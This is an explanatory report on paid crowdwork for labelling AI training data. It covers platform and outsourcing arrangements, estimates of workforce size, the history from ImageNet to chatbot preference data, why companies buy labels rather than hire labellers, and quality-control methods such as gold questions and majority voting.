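# Crowdwork for labelling AI training data: how the demand for labels created new labour markets

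## What is crowdwork for AI training data, and who takes part in it?

Crowdwork for AI training data is paid work in which people judge pictures, recordings or text so that an AI system can learn from their judgements. Companies that build AI systems buy these judgements in very large numbers, mostly through online platforms and outsourcing firms, and many of the workers have no employment contract. Some tasks take seconds and need no qualifications, while others take a doctor or lawyer hours.

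In one crowdwork task, a person opens a photograph from a car's camera, outlines a pedestrian by clicking round the edge, picks "pedestrian" from a menu and goes on to the next photograph. In another, a person reads a question put to a chatbot and two answers, then marks the better one. In a third, a lawyer writes a marking scheme for a question about whether a tenant may end a lease early, setting out the points a good answer must make, the mistakes that should lose marks, and the weight of each.

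The outline, the choice and the marking scheme are all labels. A label, or annotation, is a judgement that a person attaches to a piece of data so that developers can use it to train or test a model. A data labeller is anyone who earns money by producing labels, example answers or ratings, under whatever contract. Companies also call them annotators, taskers, raters and AI trainers. Training data is the collection of examples a model learns from. In the pedestrian example, the model predicts where the pedestrian is. Software measures how far the prediction is from the labeller's outline, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to narrow the gap. This is repeated over many thousands of photographs, and developers keep some labelled ones back to test the result.

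Labellers who help train chatbots compare answers instead of tracing outlines in images. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a model towards answers people prefer. Usually they first train a separate model to predict which answer a labeller would choose, then use its predictions in place of labellers' choices to train the chatbot. Choosing between answers is close to editing, and the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies looking for people who can judge whether a text is clear and accurate.

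Marking schemes let AI developers score work that a computer cannot check automatically. A computer can check code by running it, and models have learned a great deal from such checks, but nobody can run a financial analysis or an advertisement to see whether it works. The research blog beSpacific, excerpting a magazine investigation, reports that AI companies have together paid professionals billions of dollars for "exacting and comprehensive criteria for a job well done". Once a developer has the criteria, it can score a model's answers repeatedly without consulting the professionals who wrote them.

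Crowdwork is paid work that a company splits into tasks and offers online to a large, changing pool of people who are usually not employees. The tasks can be microtasks, which take seconds or minutes and pay by the piece, such as outlining one pedestrian in an image. They can also be much longer, such as writing a marking scheme. A salaried worker in a Nairobi office who draws the same outline is not doing crowdwork in the strict sense. But this report's account of the market includes such offices because they compete for the same contracts and employ a good part of the workforce.

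### Four ways to buy a label

The client is the company or researcher that pays for the labels. Clients nearly always reach labellers through an intermediary, which may be a platform or an outsourcing firm. A platform is a company whose software hands out tasks, checks the results and pays for them. An outsourcing firm employs labellers and sells their work. Most of the trade follows one of four arrangements.

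| Arrangement | Examples | Who sets the pay | Whose contract the labeller signs | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | Amazon Mechanical Turk | The client, task by task | The marketplace's terms of use | The client, who accepts or rejects each result |
| Platform with its own crowd | Scale AI's Remotasks and Outlier; Surge AI | The platform | The platform's user or contractor agreement | The platform, through reviewers and software |
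| Outsourcing firm | Sama, GlobalLogic, Covalen | The firm, as a wage | An employment contract with the firm or a subcontractor | The firm's supervisors, then the client |
| Network of hired experts | Mercor | The network, usually by the hour | The network's contractor agreement | Reviewers whom the network assigns, then the client |

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and closed in September 2026, was the best-known open marketplace. A client, called a "requester", posted a task with a price, a time limit and the number of people who should do it. Anyone with the right qualifications on the site could take it. The requester then accepted or rejected the result. Workers lost the fee for rejected work, and the rejection damaged their reputation. Amazon charged the requester a commission of at least 20 per cent and treated the workers as independent contractors, whom the law regards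 as self-employed.

A platform with its own crowd recruits the labellers, writes or adapts the instructions, sets the rate and delivers a finished dataset to the client. Sacra's *From Scale to Specialist Infrastructure*, a piece of investor research, says Scale AI's original advantage was combining software with a large base of contractors, whom it paid per task through Remotasks. In *An AI job boom?*, Fan Yang (2026), a researcher at Melbourne Law School, reports on interviews with ten labellers in China and Australia. Most did general work such as drawing boxes round objects in images for self-driving cars, drones and vending machines. The platforms classed them as "users", and many could not tell which company they were labelling for, or whether a person or an AI agent assessed their work. US platforms generally paid on submission, while Chinese ones often paid only after the work had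 passed assessment. Ten interviews from unfinished fieldwork cannot establish how common any of this is, though *Humans in the AI loop*, by the campaign group Privacy International, also reports that labellers often do not know whom or what their labels are for.

Outsourcing firms look more like ordinary employers. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, mentions workers at GlobalLogic who were improving Google's Gemini models, and staff in Covalen's Dublin offices whose services for Meta include AI training. These workers have contracts with the supplier, not with Google or Meta. There can also be more than one contractor between the worker and the technology company. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the American union CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, combined a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews and found people working on big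 technology companies' products through "complex webs of contractors".

The newest arrangement recruits people for what they already know. Its largest example is Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds founded in 2023 as a hiring platform. *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among the people Mercor pays by the hour. The money comes from a small group of buyers. Developers of AI models provided about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Mercor passes roughly two thirds of its revenue on to its contractors, according to a financial document reported on by the news site The Information and cited in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

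*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the experience of one of those contractors, Katya (a pseudonym). She had worked as a journalist and then in content marketing until AI automated much of that work. An AI interviewer called Melvin questioned her about her CV, and she received an offer some weeks later. She had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor then added her to a chat channel where several hundred people were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A task took hours and then went to other workers for review. The managers referred to the buyer only as "the client".

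Mercor cancelled the project within days, and Katya's next assignment was to rate conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of them apparently in Malaysia and Vietnam and practising their English. Platforms have long given this kind of rating work to much less specialised crowds. The four arrangements are types of contract, and almost any task can be done under any of them. Companies can also fit more than one arrangement. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), for example, lists Surge AI and Scale AI alongside Mercor as recruiters of bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors.

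### Moderators, couriers and freelancers

Labelling is easy to confuse with content moderation, partly because the material can be identical. A moderator decides whether a post stays up or comes down, while a labeller's judgement goes into a dataset. Labellers may also have to study disturbing images. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, told the news agency AFP that labellers must "zoom into the wounds of dead people" to outline them, as quoted by the sociologist Antonio Casilli in *New Report by AFP*. Some researchers use "data work" for both jobs, and Yang lists moderating among a data worker's tasks, so a figure for data workers may include moderators.

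Delivery and taxi work differs more obviously, because the worker has to be in a particular place. Recently, though, the companies have begun to offer both kinds of work. In October 2025 Uber announced a pilot to let US drivers do "digital tasks" on their phones between trips. Fortune (2025) listed recording speech in certain languages or accents, uploading documents such as a Spanish-language menu, and submitting photographs. Each task takes a few minutes and pays a set amount, according to Axios' *Uber wants drivers to train AI in their free time* (2025), and the supply of tasks depends on "client needs". The food-delivery company DoorDash launched an app called Tasks in March 2026. Bloomberg's *DoorDash's New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026) describes couriers filming themselves loading a dishwasher or folding clothes to help evaluate AI models.

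Strictly speaking, a courier who films a sink full of dishes is making data rather than labelling it. Not all of this work trains AI, either, since DoorDash (2026) also offers it to shops as a way to learn what is on their own shelves. But the worker still gets a small online task at a fixed price from an unnamed client, which makes the work hard to distinguish from a labelling microtask from the worker's side. Casilli (2025), in *AI, Uber, and the Great Digital Labor Convergence*, sees this as a convergence of different kinds of platform labour, and adds that Uber had collected data from its drivers for years without paying for it.

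The distinction between labelling and freelancing matters most for counting the workforce. *Working without Borders* (Datta and Chen, 2023), from the World Bank, divides online gig work into freelancing and microwork. Freelancing covers larger and longer projects, such as software or graphic design, for people with intermediate or high skills. Microwork consists of tasks that take seconds or minutes and need only basic numeracy and literacy. Freelancers typically know their client and deliver something the client wants for its own sake, such as a logo or a translation. Katya's marking schemes fit neither category, because they took skill and hours of work, as freelancing does, but she knew no more about the buyer than someone outlining pedestrians.

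### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable count of data labellers. Ordinary labour-force surveys miss most online gig work because it is sporadic and people often do it alongside another job, and platforms publish the figures that suit them. The largest numbers in circulation are from Datta and Chen, who estimate that the world has between 154 million and 435 million online gig workers, or 4.4 to 12.5 per cent of the global labour force. The range is so wide because of how they estimated its two ends.

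The researchers based their low estimate on the number of registered accounts. They identified 545 online platforms, found published numbers of registered workers for about 60 per cent of them, and trained a statistical model to predict the rest from website traffic. Because many people register on several sites, the researchers divided the total by 1.834, the average number of sites per person in their own surveys. This gave an estimate of 154 million people.

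The high estimate of 435 million online gig workers is based on a survey run between June and August 2022 in 17 low- and middle-income countries. The questionnaire appeared to internet users who had mistyped an address or landed on a dead page, and asked whether they had done "short, ONLINE tasks or jobs through a website or an app" in the past 12 months. Of the 7,015 people who completed it, 956 were online gig workers. The researchers weighted the answers to match each country's internet users, then used web traffic to scale up from countries to regions. For instance, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa had an estimated 17.5 million online gig workers and produced about 80 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's visits to gig platforms, so the estimate for the whole region was 21.7 million. The researchers then added the regions together, using older estimates for North America's 22 million.

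The low figure counts people with accounts on platforms the team could find, while the high one counts everyone who did any such work in a year. The high figure includes 106 million "marginal" workers, who spend under ten hours a week on it and get less than a quarter of their income from it. China widens the gap further, because the traffic data barely cover Chinese sites, while the survey was also run in Mandarin. Without China, the survey estimate drops to 283 million.

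Datta and Chen treat the two figures as a lower and an upper bound, and the upper one looks especially unreliable. The countries they sampled had more gig workers than their neighbours, which pushes the regional totals up. They also checked their estimates using Vietnam's official labour-force survey. For people who depend mainly on gig work, the estimates came within about 20 per cent of the official data for Vietnam and were 6 per cent lower for the Philippines. Once they included occasional workers, the estimates were more than four times too high on the same check. The survey seems tolerably accurate for people who live from online work, but not for those who do it occasionally.

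Even if accurate, the study's figure of 435 million online gig workers would not be close to the number of data labellers. One of the study's eight categories combines image tagging with answering surveys, and the other seven include web design, bookkeeping, legal consulting, marketing, data entry, software and translation. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, also notes that the estimate covers freelancing as well as microtasks, though he expects online gig work to shift towards microtasks and machine learning. The figure also leaves out some labellers, because staff on an outsourcing firm's payroll are not gig workers by the study's definition.

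### Registered is not the same as working

The number of registered accounts overstates how many people work on a platform, because accounts are free to open and people sign up out of curiosity, fail to get any work, or give up and leave the account behind. Platforms that compete for clients and investors have little reason to publish the number of active workers. In *How many online workers are there in the world?* (2021), Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany estimated that there were 163 million registered profiles. About 14 million of these, or roughly one in twelve, had ever obtained work through the platform, and only 3.3 million, or roughly one in fifty, had completed ten projects or earned $1,000. The Online Labour Observatory's *How big is the online labour workforce?* explains that these figures are extrapolated from data on 162 of 351 platforms.

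Datta and Chen give a much higher estimate of active workers, 52 million in one passage and 60 million in another. They had no records of who did what, so they took monthly website visitors and subtracted those who leave at once and an estimated quarter who are clients. This counts someone who logs in every day and finds nothing to do as active. The 14 million is the better guide to how many people have actually got work, at least on the platforms it covers. It can still miss people, because several sometimes work through one account. Datta and Chen's surveys suggest an average of 1.19 people per account.

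Mechanical Turk has far more registered workers than active ones. It had over 500,000 registered workers in 2011. Research from 2018 estimated that over 100,000 were available, with only about 2,000 working at any given moment.

The same caution applies to figures from the labelling business itself. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to beSpacific's excerpt, which sounds like the size of its pool of available workers. Mercor's figure is about 30,000, but accounts differ on the period it covers. 凤凰网 reports that many at work each week, while The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million every day. Cunningham's *Teaching AI to think* (2026), written for the payroll company Deel, counts over 70,000 AI trainers at more than 600 organisations by the end of 2025. DoorDash advertises access to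 more than 8 million couriers, nearly all of whom are at most potential labellers. These numbers can't be added up, because one person may be in several of them and each company has chosen its own definition. AFP writes of millions of people worldwide feeding information into AI models, which is plausible, but it gives no method for the estimate.

### Where they are, and who they are

In Datta and Chen's survey, about half of all online gig workers were in East Asia and the Pacific, followed by South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. For labelling alone, there are only scattered reports of where workers are. Nairobi has a Data Labelers Association with 800 members. SOMO cites an investigation into Philippine workers who label data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale AI. Yang found labellers in China and Australia, and CWA found them across the United States.

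Low wages only partly explain where crowdworkers live. Platforms' rules on access and payment also matter a great deal. About 60 per cent of Mechanical Turk's workers were in the United States in 2019, and about 90 per cent in early 2023. For years, the site's workers outside the United States and India could take their earnings only as gift certificates. Yang reports that people in China cannot access US platforms, and that those who try through a virtual private network, which disguises their location, risk losing their accounts.

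Most online gig workers are under 30, according to Datta and Chen, and more than half of those outside rich countries do gig work for less than ten hours a week. Expert labellers are a different group. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off corporate professionals, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who label in the evenings, and holders of new advanced degrees who cannot find a post. Some of the general labellers Yang interviewed were looking for full-time jobs, and others could not get one because of a disability or pregnancy. Some companies now recruit through local government schemes for disabled people, who are less likely to quit because the job is often their last resort.

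## Why did the demand for labels create crowdwork instead of ordinary jobs?

A model trained on only a few examples tends to learn their incidental features. If it trains on five photographs of cats, all taken indoors, it may learn to recognise carpets instead of cats. Researchers call it overfitting when a model does well on pictures it has already seen but badly on new ones. More pictures help because they all show a cat, but the carpet, light and camera angle vary.

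The returns also shrink as a collection grows. *Where have we been?*, Li and Deng's 2017 talk on the picture collection ImageNet, quotes a study which found that performance on vision tasks rises "linearly with orders of magnitude" of training data. This means that each tenfold increase in data brings the same improvement. If going from 10,000 pictures to 100,000 improves a model by a certain amount, improving it by that amount again takes a million pictures.

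In the mid-2000s researchers had far fewer than a million labelled pictures. According to Li and Deng, one widely used collection, Caltech 101, had 9,000 pictures and another, PASCAL VOC, had 30,000. Experts labelled the PASCAL pictures, according to lecture slides from Georgia Tech, and the collection was small enough for them to manage.

### Unpaid players

The first attempt to get labels by the million relied on unpaid players. Labelling by hand was tedious and therefore "extremely costly", the computer scientists von Ahn and Dabbish wrote in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (2004), so they turned it into the ESP Game. The game paired strangers at random and showed both the same picture. They could not communicate, and they scored when both had typed the same word. Since they had only the picture in common, the easiest way to agree was to describe it. The word they agreed on became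 a label, and later pairs could not use it for that picture.

Between August and December 2003, 13,630 people played the ESP Game and produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Thirty-three of them played for more than 50 hours each. Von Ahn and Dabbish calculated that 5,000 people playing round the clock could put a label on every picture in Google's index in 31 days.

A developer who collects labels through a game gets whatever labels the players feel like giving. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) points out that people in a hurry name things at the most obvious level, so they type "bird" and seldom "sparrow" or "vertebrate". Their labels can also be ambiguous, since "bank" could mean a river bank or a financial one. It is hard to make a popular game out of telling 147 breeds of dog apart, but a developer can pay people to do it.

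### One cent and upwards

Amazon opened Mechanical Turk on 2 November 2005. People usually ask computers to do things, and *Announcing Amazon Mechanical Turk* (AWS, 2005) presented the service as a way for a computer program to ask a person instead. The name comes from an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside.

Amazon built Mechanical Turk for its own tasks, few of which had to do with training AI. Jeff Barr and Luis Felipe Cabrera, who both worked at Amazon, described some of them in the magazine ACM Queue in 2006. People had to sort out conflicting product details that merchants had added to Amazon's catalogue, check whether the text on scanned pages of Japanese books ran across or down, and pick the best photograph of each shop for a street-level business directory. There could be millions of such items one day and a different kind of work the next, which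 "ruled out simply adjusting staffing levels".

A client's program could submit tasks and collect the answers automatically, so for the programmer it was much like using any other software. Clients paid in advance, from one cent a task, plus 10 per cent for Amazon. By 2008 they no longer needed to write a program. AWS's *Announcing New Web-Based Tools for Mechanical Turk* (2008) described a website where clients could create hundreds of thousands of tasks "in a matter of minutes".

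*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested whether labels bought this way were any good. The researchers took five language tasks that experts had already answered and collected ten Mechanical Turk answers for each item. In one task, workers rated the emotions in a headline from 0 to 100. In another, they decided whether one sentence followed from another. The 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

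A single worker usually did worse than a single expert, but averaging several workers' answers cancelled out many of their mistakes. When rating emotions in headlines, about four workers together matched one expert. It took only two for anger but nine for surprise, and even ten were not enough for fear. In a third task, workers chose which sense of the word "president" a text was using. Their majority answer differed from the experts' on one of 177 examples, and the experts were wrong on that one. A model trained on the workers' emotion ratings could also do as well as one trained on the experts'.

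Snow and colleagues tested only questions that people could answer by choosing an option or a number, so their results don't show that strangers can write a good paragraph. But the results were encouraging for the kind of label that computer vision needed.

### ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, and her team aimed to find 500 to 1,000 clean pictures for most of the roughly 80,000 noun entries in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. Search engines could supply more than 10,000 candidates per entry, but only about one in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them all.

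Li first thought of hiring undergraduates at $10 an hour. In their slides, Li and Deng calculated that checking the pictures would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years without sleep. They assumed 40,000 categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second. That is about 167,000 hours, which would take one person some 90 years of full-time work and cost about $1.7 million at the undergraduates' rate. Li's applications for federal grants were failing at the time.

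The team then tried having software choose the pictures and people correct its choices. They gave this up because a collection made by software could only be as good as the best software of its day, which they wanted to improve on. A graduate student then told Li about Mechanical Turk, which solved the problem.

Between 2007 and 2010, 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked candidate pictures for ImageNet. In each task, a worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and picked out those that contained the thing defined. Several people judged each picture, and a hard category such as "Burmese cat" needed more judges than "cat". When Deng and colleagues published the collection in 2009, it held 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories. An independent group checked a sample of 80 categories and found 99.7 per cent of the pictures correct. ImageNet later grew to 15 million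 pictures.

If the team's estimate of 167,000 hours was roughly right, each worker did an average of about three and a half hours of work over three years, which was too little to advertise as a job.

ImageNet also created much of the later demand for labels. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest to recognise the objects in its pictures, and in 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won by more than ten percentage points. Neural networks were an old idea that had lacked the data and computing power to do well on this kind of problem. By 2016 the contest's error rate had fallen from 28 per cent to 3 per cent, and companies had good reason to want large labelled collections of their own.

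### Street scenes and Scale AI

Carmakers were among the first to want labels in bulk. A self-driving car has to recognise what its own cameras see, so ImageNet's pictures of huskies were of little use. Labellers also had to trace around every object in a picture, rather than just answer yes or no. Schmidt, in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, dates the car industry's high demand for labels from 2017. Tubaro and Casilli (2019), in *Micro-work, Artificial Intelligence and the Automotive Industry*, count the industry among the largest clients for microtasks.

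Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI in 2016, shortly before the demand for labels took off. Scale sold clients finished labels, whereas Mechanical Turk left them to manage the work themselves. In 2018, Amazon tried to reposition Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool for AI training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026).

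### Forty contractors, then doctors and lawyers

Chatbots needed fewer but more capable labellers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors from the freelancing site Upwork and Scale AI.

The contractors first wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the model on 12,725 prompts with such answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,207 other prompts. Each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, so about 40 people supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, which OpenAI used as preference data. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time.

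OpenAI screened these people before hiring them. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts and listed the cultural groups for which they felt able to spot offensive language. Those hired got training, detailed instructions that changed during the project, and a chat room where researchers answered their questions. Of the 19 who filled in a survey about themselves, 17 had a degree, and the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis.

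As chatbots improved, fewer people could usefully judge them. Most adults can say which of two short stories they prefer, but it takes legal training to say reliably which of two clauses would hold up in court. Developers now want expert judgement in law, medicine, programming and finance, which explains the rise of Mercor and other firms that recruit professionals by the hour.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale and hired Wang to work on "superintelligence" (O'Brien, 2025, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*). The shares carry no votes, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and the price valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Scale, said the agreement would greatly expand Scale's data work for Meta. Scale had also been labelling data for Google and OpenAI,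 which now had to consider whether to keep buying from a company that a competitor nearly half owned.

### When to hire and when to buy

At each of these stages, developers could have hired labellers as employees. Economists usually approach that choice through Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well.

Coase (1937) argued in *The Nature of the Firm* that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out what is on offer and at what price, then negotiate each exchange separately. Economists now call these transaction costs; Coase called them "marketing costs" (Essential Scholars, 2023). An employer avoids many of them by making one contract and then telling the employee what to do. So a firm should hire workers if managing them costs less than buying the same work piece by piece, and otherwise buy the work.

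For labelling, the comparison can be put in simple terms. Suppose an employed labeller costs *w* per paid hour and has labelling to do for a share *u* of those hours. An hour of actual labelling then costs *w*/*u*. Suppose a contractor charges *p* for an hour's work, and that finding, instructing and checking the contractor adds *t*. Buying is cheaper when

*p* + *t* < *w*/*u*

In a hypothetical example, an employee who is paid for every hour at a cost of $12 costs $15 per hour of labelling if busy 80 per cent of the time, and $30 if busy 40 per cent of the time. A contractor who charges $15 per hour of labelling, with $5 of overheads on top, costs $20, so hiring the contractor saves money only in the second case.

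Demand for labels comes in bursts, which keeps *u* low. Barr and Cabrera's account of Amazon is the clearest evidence. ImageNet also needed a huge workforce for three years and then stopped, and Mercor cancelled the first project it gave Katya, the former journalist, within days. The skills needed also change, which lowers *u* further. Somebody whom Amazon hired to read Japanese has nothing to do once the Japanese books are finished, and a chatbot developer may want lawyers this month and osteopaths the next.

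Software brought down *t*. Barr and Cabrera write that before Mechanical Turk, companies often scrapped projects that needed a large network of people, because setting up and managing the network would have cost more than the work was worth. No personnel department could recruit, contract and pay somebody for a two-second judgement, but a website with automatic qualification tests and payments could do it for a fraction of a cent.

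But *t* stays low only if the client can explain the task in writing and check the results remotely, for instance by asking several people the same question. A question like "Is there a dog in this picture?" easily meets both conditions. Barr and Cabrera advised clients to keep every task self-contained and free of context, which helps keep *t* low.

This explains well why developers did not hire labellers themselves, but it is weaker as an explanation of crowdwork. Coase observed that an invention can make it cheaper to manage people as well as to trade with them, and he thought the telephone and telegraph would tend to make firms larger. Software that distributes tasks to strangers can distribute them equally well to employees, in an office or at home.

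The other weakness is that *u* may be low for each client but not for the supplier. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) studied microtasks behind voice assistants, self-driving cars and connected devices, and concluded that this work is a lasting part of how companies produce AI. A platform that serves Google, OpenAI and Meta can move people from one client's project to another's when the first ends, much as a temp agency does. So when a developer buys labelling instead of hiring labellers, the supplier still has to decide whether to employ the labellers or buy from them. Bursts of demand give the supplier less reason than the developer to avoid employing them.

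### Labellers on a payroll

Some suppliers do employ labellers in ordinary jobs. In 2018 Brenda, from the Kibera slum in Nairobi, labelled street scenes for self-driving cars at the outsourcing firm Samasource, now called Sama. She outlined people, cars, road signs and lane markings, and marked whether the sky was cloudy or bright. Mind Matters (2018), quoting a BBC report, describes eight-hour shifts at $9 a day, with a thousand co-workers. Platform labellers do much the same work from home and are paid by the task, so the work itself does not require crowdwork.

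An office of this kind can cover its costs if the supplier keeps it busy and its labellers improve with practice. Both conditions seem plausible for street scenes, since test cars keep producing footage and the rules for outlining objects in it take time to learn. Some of the companies in Fan Yang's research in China and Australia also look for recruits who are unlikely to quit, which makes sense only if experienced labellers are worth keeping. Low wages also help, because idle hours then cost less.

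Even when labellers work in offices, the companies that need the labels can still buy them from a supplier instead of hiring the workers. The carmakers bought their labels from Samasource, and Google buys work on its Gemini models from GlobalLogic. Meta went further than most in its deal with Scale, securing a supply of data and hiring the chief executive, but it left the labelling to Scale instead of hiring the workforce.

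Developers keep some labelling for their own staff. To screen candidates for InstructGPT's labelling work, OpenAI's researchers labelled sensitive texts and ranked answers themselves, then checked which candidates agreed with them. Coase's reasoning would lead us to expect this, since OpenAI could hardly buy the standard it would use to judge the people selling it labels. This in-house labelling was only a small part of the total work.

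The other InstructGPT labellers fit Coase's theory less well. An employment contract is most useful to a buyer who cannot specify the work exactly in advance, and OpenAI could not, because its instructions changed during the project and the labellers had to use judgement and talk to the researchers regularly. Forty is also a small number of people for a company to hire. OpenAI used contractors anyway, perhaps because the project had an end date, or perhaps because contractors were cheaper and easier to let go.

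### Avoiding the costs of employment

The main rival explanation for crowdwork is that it let companies avoid the costs of employment law. Amazon treated Mechanical Turk's workers as independent contractors, so it paid no payroll taxes on their earnings and nobody guaranteed them a minimum wage or overtime. Such arrangements save money for as long as they last, though courts may not accept them. Coase noted that governments may treat an exchange differently depending on whether it takes place inside a firm or on a market. His example was a sales tax, which falls on purchases and so favours hiring, whereas employment law favours contracting work out.

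The prices in Snow and colleagues' experiment show how much a minimum wage would have mattered. They paid $2 for 7,000 emotion ratings. The US federal minimum wage was then about $6 an hour, so $2 would have bought 20 minutes of an employee's time, and the employee would have had to produce nearly six ratings a second. Such a low price was possible only because no minimum wage applied and some people were willing to work for almost nothing. Better software for hiring people cannot account for it.

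Crowdwork was attractive for its speed as well as its low cost. Li was ready to pay undergraduates $10 an hour but dropped the idea because the work would have taken decades. Mechanical Turk offered thousands of people at once, more than Princeton could have recruited at any wage it could afford. Barr and Cabrera also stress surges in demand and do not mention payroll taxes. However, they were promoting an Amazon product and would have had little reason to mention the taxes even if these had been a major factor in the decision.

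The two explanations are harder to separate for expert labellers. A developer that pays a doctor several times the minimum wage is avoiding the commitments of employment rather than the minimum wage. Those commitments include notice periods, sick pay, and a salary for the weeks when it has no medical questions to ask, and their costs are high because demand comes in bursts.

If a platform has tasks for the same people most of the year and still engages them as contractors, bursts of demand cannot be the reason, and the saving on employment costs probably is. When a platform does have slack periods, contractors bear the cost by waiting unpaid for tasks, whereas an employer would pay its staff for those hours.

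## How is a large labelling job split into tasks and checked?

Clients who buy labels from strangers cannot watch them work, so the job has to include checks on the work. For example, a news site that wants a model to spot abusive comments might order labels for 100,000 comments. Labellers would see one comment at a time and mark it "abusive" or "acceptable".

The client first writes instructions that define the two labels and explain how to choose between them in awkward cases, such as a comment that repeats an insult to object to it. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) report in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that instructions for experts can run to many pages, while those for crowdworkers often fit on the task screen. The researchers surveyed the advice on running labelling projects, then examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets to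 see how many followed it.

Next, the project's managers run a pilot. They label a small batch, preferably full of difficult comments, and rewrite the instructions wherever they disagreed. They should then repeat this with the sort of people who will do the full job, because managers rely on knowledge they never wrote down. The pilot also shows how long a comment takes, and so what to pay. If pilot labellers need 15 seconds per comment, 5 cents a label works out at $12 for an hour of uninterrupted labelling. A client who times only the managers will probably set the pay too low.

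Only about 22 per cent of the publications with human labelling mention a pilot, though some projects may have run one without reporting it. Without a pilot, labellers find the gaps in the instructions during the job, and the client may count their guesses as errors.

### Choosing the labellers

The easiest way to choose labellers is by their record. Clients on Mechanical Turk could require a minimum number of completed tasks and a minimum share accepted. They could also restrict a job to people Amazon called Master Workers, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic mainly used US-based Master Workers for its early preference data. The company picked the most prolific of them and did not screen them for label quality.

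Filtering workers by their past records may not improve the quality of the work. Klie and colleagues cite research from 2021 that found no clear relation between the two. The filters also put newcomers at a disadvantage, since they must complete many badly paid tasks before better clients will consider them.

A qualification test directly measures how well candidates do the task. Candidates label sample comments, and the client compares their answers with its own. Klie and colleagues recommend such tests over filters and suggest paying candidates to take them. Otherwise, all candidates, including those who fail, do this labelling unpaid.

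Platforms for expert labellers test candidates at greater length. Mercor's AI interviews, like the one Katya had, last 20 minutes, and some candidates also do written exercises, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors. Passing an assessment counts for later projects of the same kind, so candidates repeat fewer assessments. Even so, Mercor had held more than 100,000 interviews by February 2025, which at 20 minutes each took candidates over 33,000 hours.

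### Gold questions

The platform hands out the comments in batches and sends each comment to several labellers, who do not see one another's answers. It also hides gold questions, whose answers the client already knows, among the real comments. Labellers who get too many gold questions wrong may have to retrain or redo a batch, or may lose access to the job.

A short run of gold questions measures a labeller's accuracy only roughly. If each question has two possible answers and the pass mark is eight out of ten, a labeller who is right 90 per cent of the time will still fail about one check in 14 by chance, while someone who guesses at random will pass about one in 18. The client can reduce both risks by using more gold questions, but it has to pay for answers it already knows.

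Some gold answers may be wrong. Klie and colleagues list estimates of the share of wrong labels in several well-known datasets. The estimate for ImageNet is 5.8 per cent, although the early check of 80 categories found almost no mistakes. For GoEmotions, a collection of texts labelled by emotion, the share may be as high as 30 per cent. If 6 per cent of a client's gold answers are wrong, a labeller who never makes a mistake will score 94 per cent.

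### Combining several answers

For each comment, the client usually keeps the most common answer. If each of three labellers is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. At 80 per cent accuracy, their sum is 0.512 + 0.384, or 89.6 per cent.

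| Accuracy of one labeller | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Majority voting improves accuracy much more when the labellers are good than when they are mediocre. If misleading instructions cause most labellers to get the answer wrong, extra votes make the result worse.

The calculation does not hold when labellers make the same mistakes. If one comment in ten is sarcastic in a way that every labeller misreads, and each labeller is right about 89 per cent of the time on the rest, each is still right on 80 per cent of all comments. But a majority of three is now right on only 86.9 per cent, and adding more labellers cannot raise that figure above 90. *Max-MIG* (2019), which proposes a method for such cases, gives the example of junior experts who tend to make the same mistakes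 because they learned from the same senior colleague.

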